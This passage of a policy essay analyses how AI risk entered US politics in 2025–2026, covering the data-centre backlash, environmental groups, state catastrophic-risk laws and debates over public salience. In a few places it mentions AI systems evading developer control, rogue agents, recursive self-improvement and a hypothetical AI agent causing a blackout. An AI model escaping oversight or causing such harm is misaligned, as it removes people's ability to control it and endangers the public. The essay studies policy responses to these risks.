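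Politicians changed position quickly. In 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, called his state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he said Texas would stop issuing new data-centre permits, then lost to an opponent who wanted a full moratorium (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support tighter rules and 12 support bans or moratoriums (Associated Press, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*).

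The dispute over data centres is much closer to Baumgartner and Jones's account of agenda change, in which opponents reframe an issue and take it to a new venue, than to Birkland's, which centres on sudden events. For years, governors and developers had presented data centres as a source of investment and jobs. Opponents presented them as a burden on the neighbours and took the dispute to town councils and ballots, where a large turnout of residents has more influence than a company's lobbyists.

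It is less clear that data centres decided the elections. Edwards cites a Newsweek analysis in which the strongest supporters of faster data-centre development were the most likely to lose their seats, but many of those supporters were presumably Republicans, who had a terrible year. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This is better evidence, but it can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

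People may also vote against a data centre for reasons other than AI. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, while only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. CBS News also found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Dislike of AI may make people more likely to object to a data centre, even when they give other reasons.

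The resulting rules govern land, water and electricity, so a town that bans a data centre doesn't change what any AI model can do. Many such bans across the country could still affect catastrophic risk, because companies need data centres to train and run advanced models. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026). Such moratoriums might slow AI development or just move the data centres to another country.

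### How environmental groups connect local costs to power

Environmental groups are obvious candidates to connect a water bill to a structural risk from AI. For *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, Low (2026) interviewed nine people who work at such groups and analysed eight reports and other documents.

Small groups that combine digital rights with environmental work took up AI before most of the big traditional organisations, as did campaign networks and a few national branches of larger bodies. In many organisations, the work fell to whoever looked after technology. One interviewee, from a branch with about 150 staff, said only two or three people there worked on AI, some part-time.

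These groups use the idea of justice to connect issues that would otherwise belong to separate campaigns. They argue that the same few companies use up local water and power, collect people's data, sell AI tools to oil firms and lobby governments for weak rules. This argument turns a local complaint into one about concentrated power, which is a structural risk. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement along these lines for the AI summit in Paris.

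Low's evidence covers what the groups argue but not whether any government listened. He found interviewees partly through recommendations from other groups, so the sample may overstate how much the organisations agree. The groups worry about the power of large companies, but people could break up those companies and still lose influence to AI systems run by many small ones. The groups' argument therefore does not extend to gradual disempowerment.

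### Catastrophic risk without a catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. No company paused, but President Biden's executive order that October required developers to report safety tests of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

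California had a similar reversal but later passed a law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on catastrophic risk, in September 2024. He asked a group of experts for advice and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws.

| Law | Signed | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
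| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar transparency rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

No AI disaster preceded these laws, and AI was not a leading voting issue. Kingdon's account of agenda-setting explains them best. Specialists had spent years drafting proposals and had learned from a veto what the governor would accept, and some legislators wanted to be known for the subject. The laws also cost a state little and apply to only a handful of rich companies.

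A similar bill in Utah failed. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, and also child-protection plans if they ran popular chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It failed even though it covered child safety, a more vivid risk, alongside catastrophic risk. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the fight evidently didn't ruin his standing with his party's voters.

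By September 2026, warnings about rogue AI agents had brought catastrophic risk back into the national news. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed.

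On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. The task force puts AI risk on the president's agenda without committing him to any rule.

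*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus after the midterms. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

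### Does the record show neglect?

Policymakers have paid attention to catastrophic AI risk. Three large states have laws on it, and Congress has bills, a caucus and competing drafts. Congress has not done much more about most vivid AI harms than about catastrophic risk. The main exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

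Far more states have acted on chatbots than on catastrophic risk, even allowing for the fact that the count of 464 includes health-care bills. The laws on catastrophic risk are also weaker relative to the harm they address. New York can prohibit a chatbot from keeping secrets with a child, and a court can shut the chatbot down. The RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a safety framework, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

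Content analysis, in which researchers classify what a text discusses, measures attention better than counting bills, which gives a trivial bill the same weight as a serious one. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz used it to study 30 years of New York Times articles about AI. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in recent years. The paper was therefore covering loss of control well before ChatGPT. Applying the same method to transcripts of legislative hearings would show whether legislators bring up loss of control as often as risks to children.

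In the dispute over state AI laws, rules on catastrophic risk are less secure than rules protecting minors. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The original FRONTIER Act would let states keep their rules protecting minors but stop them from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would allow stricter state laws of both kinds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

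*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia thinks states should handle child safety and Washington should handle catastrophic risks, because catastrophic risks cross state lines. This is a reasonable argument, but in practice it would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, which has not been passing AI laws, while the states, which have, would handle the more vivid harms.

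### Laws that address structural risks

SB 53 shows how a law on catastrophic risk can leave out slow risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". This can include an AI system evading its developer's control, but it excludes gradual disempowerment, however severe, because that harm builds up over time rather than in one incident.

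Still, some of these laws address structural causes. Because they bind every large developer, they weaken the competitive pressure to skip safety work, at least where the state has jurisdiction. SB 53 also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would make researchers slightly less dependent on a few large companies. If Congress adopted Trahan's rules on recursive self-improvement, outsiders could see how much of their own research AI developers were handing over to AI, but neither those rules nor the state laws would stop a race between countries.

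The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to "society as a whole", without requiring that the harm come from a single incident. It also requires that people be able to oversee AI systems used for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a state benefit. In an office where staff check fewer decisions every year, this rule could slow the decline. But European lawmakers have delayed key parts of the Act, and the rule works only if overseers have enough time to disagree with the system's output.

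Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed a diffuse harm rather than a catastrophic one: discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. People may never learn that such a system treated them unfairly. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. The original law had many more opponents than SB 53 because it applied to many ordinary businesses.

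### The dispute over salience

Colorado's retreat illustrates Pepper Culpepper's argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, and lose much of their advantage once voters start to care. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported in 2014 that, across 1,779 policy questions, the preferences of average Americans had almost no independent effect on federal policy, while the rich and organised interests did have an effect. Critics answered that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate.

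Campaigners who want to use vivid harms to build public pressure hope that parents angry about chatbots and residents angry about data centres will make it politically risky for politicians to side with the industry.

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, thinks drawing public attention to AI policy will backfire. AI affects people through complicated systems, so voters can't easily tell what it has caused. Once job losses from AI become a big issue, he expects people to blame AI for unemployment from any source and politicians to connect AI to whatever they already campaign on. He also expects support for a policy to depend more on inflation or the news than on the policy's merits. He would therefore keep rules that need precision, including those on the most advanced models, out of public view for as long as possible. He makes an exception for measures that can't pass without public pressure,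 such as large-scale redistribution.

Leicht also thinks a broad public coalition is better at blocking a policy than at designing one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Musicians worried about imitation and people worried about extinction had both opposed the ban without having to agree on what the states should do.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits his prediction. Candidates made data centres part of a campaign about the cost of living. New York's ban on flattery, which doesn't define the term, is the kind of imprecise rule he fears. The three state laws on catastrophic risk, which are better targeted, passed while few voters were paying attention.

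But staying quiet did not protect the bill in Utah, where a single letter from the White House seems to have been enough to stop it. Raising salience doesn't end lobbying, either. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. Culpepper's argument requires only that lobbying work less well when voters are watching, and the chatbot laws have kept getting stricter despite the companies' lobbying.

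Leicht replies that supporters of AI regulation have money and good access in Washington, so AI policy isn't a fight between poor charities and a rich industry. The election finances partly support this. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict AI rules, started with more than $100 million. Public First, which wants more regulation, received at least $20 million from Anthropic. International Business Times reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, while the funds focused on AI safety did well. These results come from a single election in which Democrats did very well.

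Leicht's proposal also faces a democratic objection, which he admits troubles him deeply. The proposal would delay the public's say on a technology that could affect everyone. He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards. This answer is reasonable for a disclosure law that a later legislature can repeal, but much weaker for decisions that voters couldn't reverse, such as letting a company build a system that nobody can control.

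On balance, Leicht is more convincing than his opponents on how to write a good rule, but less so on how to keep it in place. His advice to keep advanced AI out of politics is also getting harder to follow, because most Americans tell pollsters that it may threaten human survival. For issues that are already prominent, he recommends preparing sensible proposals before politicians adopt bad ones, which even campaigners who disagree with him about everything else could accept.

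### When an event widens the response and when it narrows it

The Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipping companies replace single-hulled tankers and raised their liability for spills. It also effectively banned the Exxon Valdez from Prince William Sound, by barring any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989, two days before the accident. The law dealt well with tankers but did not change the country's dependence on oil.

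The financial crisis of 2008 produced a broader response. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the damage spread to companies that had done nothing unusual. This showed how the institutions depended on one another and made it hard to treat the crisis as one bank's mistake. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system.

An event can also lead to action on a diffuse harm if someone has already written a general law. When the public learned in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, campaigners in California were already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. Legislators passed a privacy law within about a week to keep that measure off the ballot. The law covered large companies in general, not only Facebook, and about 20 states now have similar laws.

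A narrow law can be widened later if it gives a regulator powers that officials can extend. The campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen posts about self-harm on social media, did much to bring about Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. In early 2026 the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children. The government then announced that it would extend the Act to cover AI chatbots, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). But both the Act and its planned extension concerned harm to identifiable people, and neither moved towards addressing competition between AI companies.

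Suppose an AI agent causes a regional blackout, and its developer had cut testing short to keep up with a rival. If investigators look only at the agent, legislators may ban such agents from power grids but do nothing about the competitive pressure to cut testing. If investigators also ask why the developer cut testing short, legislators have a reason to require testing from every developer. The new House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. Its members could decide now to examine commercial pressure as well as faulty software.

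Gradual disempowerment may involve no incident to investigate, so Kingdon's observation that a statistic can open a policy window is more useful. Governments already publish the share of national income that goes to workers, and they could also publish how many official decisions a person still reviews. A steep fall in either number would at least give reporters something to cover and legislators a subject for a hearing.
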